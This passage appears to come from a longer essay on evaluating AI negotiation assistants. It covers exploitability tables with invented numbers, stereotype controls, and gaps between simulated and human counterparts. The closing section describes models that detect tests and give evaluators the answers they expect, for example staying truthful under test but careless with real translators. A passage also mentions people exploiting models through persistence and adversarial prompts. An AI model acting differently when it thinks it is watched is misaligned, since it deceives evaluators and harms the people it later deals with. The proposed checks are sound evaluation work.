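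Both sincere translators and opportunists may demand 500, which limits how accurately any assistant can tell them apart from the demand alone. The test should therefore sometimes provide better evidence, such as a second brochure with the hours reversed, and compare the assistant with an ideal observer given the same evidence. It should also score separately whether the assistant identified the standard the translator was asserting and whether it correctly judged the translator's belief in that standard.

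A developer should vary the hours, fees and outside options and keep some cases unpublished. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which re-examines an earlier negotiation benchmark, points out that comparisons between models are unfair if test material has leaked into their training data.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer compares three assistants for the designer, who believes shares should match contributions. The first always insists on 600 for the designer. The second accepts any standard the translator asserts. The third asks for evidence, such as a promise to apply the same rule to later jobs, and concedes only if the translator provides it. Assume that 80 percent of sincere translators and 20 percent of opportunists pass this check.

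Sincere translators walk away if they get less than their standard requires. Opportunists settle for 400 if their claim fails or they make none. The next table shows the designer's average gain under these invented assumptions.

| Assistant | Sincere: equal shares | Sincere: equal gains | Sincere: contribution | Opportunist: equal shares | Opportunist: equal gains | Opportunist: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
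| Insists on hours | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Accepts any standard | 300 | 350 | 400 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
| Checks first | 240 | 280 | 400 | 380 | 390 | 400 |

If all six kinds of translator are equally common, the overall results are:

| Assistant | Designer's average gain | Deal rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on hours | 267 | 67% | 0 |
| Accepts any standard | 350 | 100% | 100 |
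| Checks first | 348 | 93% | 20 |

The assistant that accepts any standard has the best average gain and the best deal rate, but it is the easiest to exploit. An opportunist gains 400 from it by demanding equal shares and 300 by saying nothing. The assistant that checks first earns the designer almost as much and gives opportunists a fifth of the reward for bluffing.

The ranking by average gain depends on how many opportunists the tester includes. If they make up more than about 52 percent of translators, checking first earns more than always accepting. Exploitability does not depend on the tester's guess at their share, so it is a better warning of what will happen when more translators learn to bluff.

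### Controls

To test whether the assistant stereotypes people, the tester can rerun the same negotiations and change only the translator's name, nationality or language. Any consistent change in the assistant's offers is a response to that detail. Detecting small differences takes many runs. If offers typically vary by 80 around their average, the tester needs about 250 negotiations per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 20. Comparisons between languages also need several translations of each message, to rule out effects of wording.

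Another control changes the facts while keeping the standard the same. Two translators both believe in equal gains, but only one can prove an outside option of 200. The assistant should offer that translator more. It should not raise its offer when a translator who believes in equal shares shows the same proof, because that translator's fair share is 500 either way.

The tester should also let opponents learn. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a finding by Schneider and colleagues (2024) that people could easily exploit language models through persistence and adversarial prompts. A fixed opportunist with three prepared claims may miss such weaknesses. A better test would give opponents the records of earlier negotiations, let them try over many rounds, and compare their earnings at the start and the end. They should be free to invent standards, repeat a refused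 demand, or start again under another name. If their earnings keep rising, the first measurement underestimated how exploitable the agent is.

### Simulated counterparts and real people

A simulated translator who accepts too readily would make a stubborn assistant look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar problem in customer service. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The best model scored 76 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human customers, while groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. More capable models were not generally more realistic.

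People also hold out in ways that models may not. In the house negotiations run by Shah and colleagues, people held firm for long periods between sudden concessions. They scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on an index of that firmness, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer.

A simulator may also represent some groups better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited customers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shopping tasks. They measured the mismatch between people and simulated customers as

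gap = Σ w × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated customers|,

where the sum runs over levels of task difficulty and w is the proportion of tasks at each level. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for the first group and 18.9 for Indians.

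A negotiation tester could use the same formula, with deal rates in place of success rates and the columns of the cross-play table in place of difficulty levels. Comparing overall averages is not enough. If real responders in two societies accept an offer 90 and 50 percent of the time, a simulator that accepts it 70 percent of the time in both matches the average but is off by 20 points in each. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) assigned profiles from an international survey of values to simulated people, who offered an average of 41 out of 100 in an ultimatum game. That average is well within the human range, but it does not show that an agent with an Egyptian profile bargains like an Egyptian.

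González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, had GPT-3.5 play members of six small-scale societies, using profiles compiled from the web. Some patterns resembled those from fieldwork. For example, the simulated Machiguenga and Tsimane played more selfishly than the simulated Aché. But the simulated responders rejected offers more often than real people do. This is a serious error for a negotiation test, since real Tsimane and Aché responders had rejected none of 121 offers. The researchers note that most of the source material came from Western writers. GPT-3.5 may also have seen the published results of the original experiments during training. As a stricter check, the researchers suggest simulating a society that nobody has studied and then running the experiment there.

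Simulated negotiators can also vary their behaviour without being realistic. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), groups of five agents negotiated over regulations for up to 15 turns. Without structured notes, they failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning on softened their positions in 93 percent of runs and never followed the same path twice, yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. Simple programs that followed textbook concession strategies usually reached agreement under the same rules. A tester should therefore check how often simulated translators settle and walk away, not just whether their conversations differ.

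Because of these problems, the test needs real participants, who should come from several societies and bargain over real money. Before they meet the assistant, they could divide money between two strangers in several situations, with no stake of their own. Their choices would show the tester what standards they hold, independently of what they say in the negotiation. Niszczota and Antoniou, whose research on bargaining by language models covered only Britain and the United States, call for studies in non-Western and less developed countries.

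Simulations can still reduce the cost of testing. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a method that adds model predictions to human observations to make the results more precise. The human data keep the conclusions valid for people. A developer could use simulated translators to find an assistant's weaknesses, then spend the budget for human participants on the cases where those weaknesses matter most.

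Participants should also judge how the assistant treated them. Organisational psychologists use a questionnaire by Jason Colquitt that covers respectful treatment and the quality of explanations. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) adapts it for AI agents, with questions such as whether the other side was polite and gave honest, sufficient reasons. In a small simulation, agents' willingness to accept a division depended on the tone and justification of the offer, even when the division stayed the same.

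Language models answered the questions in that simulation, but people should answer them in a real test. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated service agents more favourably than human customers did, by 18 percent of the scale overall. Even people can be satisfied with a bad deal, as the participants in Anthropic's market for used belongings were. The tester could ask the translators for ratings twice, first right after the negotiation and again after showing them what the assistant knew and what other translators received. A much lower second rating would suggest that the assistant had been pleasant but not fair.

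### Models that recognise a test

An assistant may negotiate differently if it suspects a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that models that notice a test may give the answers evaluators expect. In a negotiation, such a model might state every fact correctly and refuse to bluff during a test, but become careless with real translators.

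The tester can check whether the assistant behaves differently when it recognizes a test by running the same negotiations in two versions. One has obvious signs of a test, such as a counterpart named "Translator 3" and perfectly round figures. The other has a plausible email history, an untidy invoice and a client with a website. If the assistant makes fewer false statements or is harder to exploit in the first version, the developer should rely on the results from the second and check them against records of real negotiations that both parties have agreed to share.
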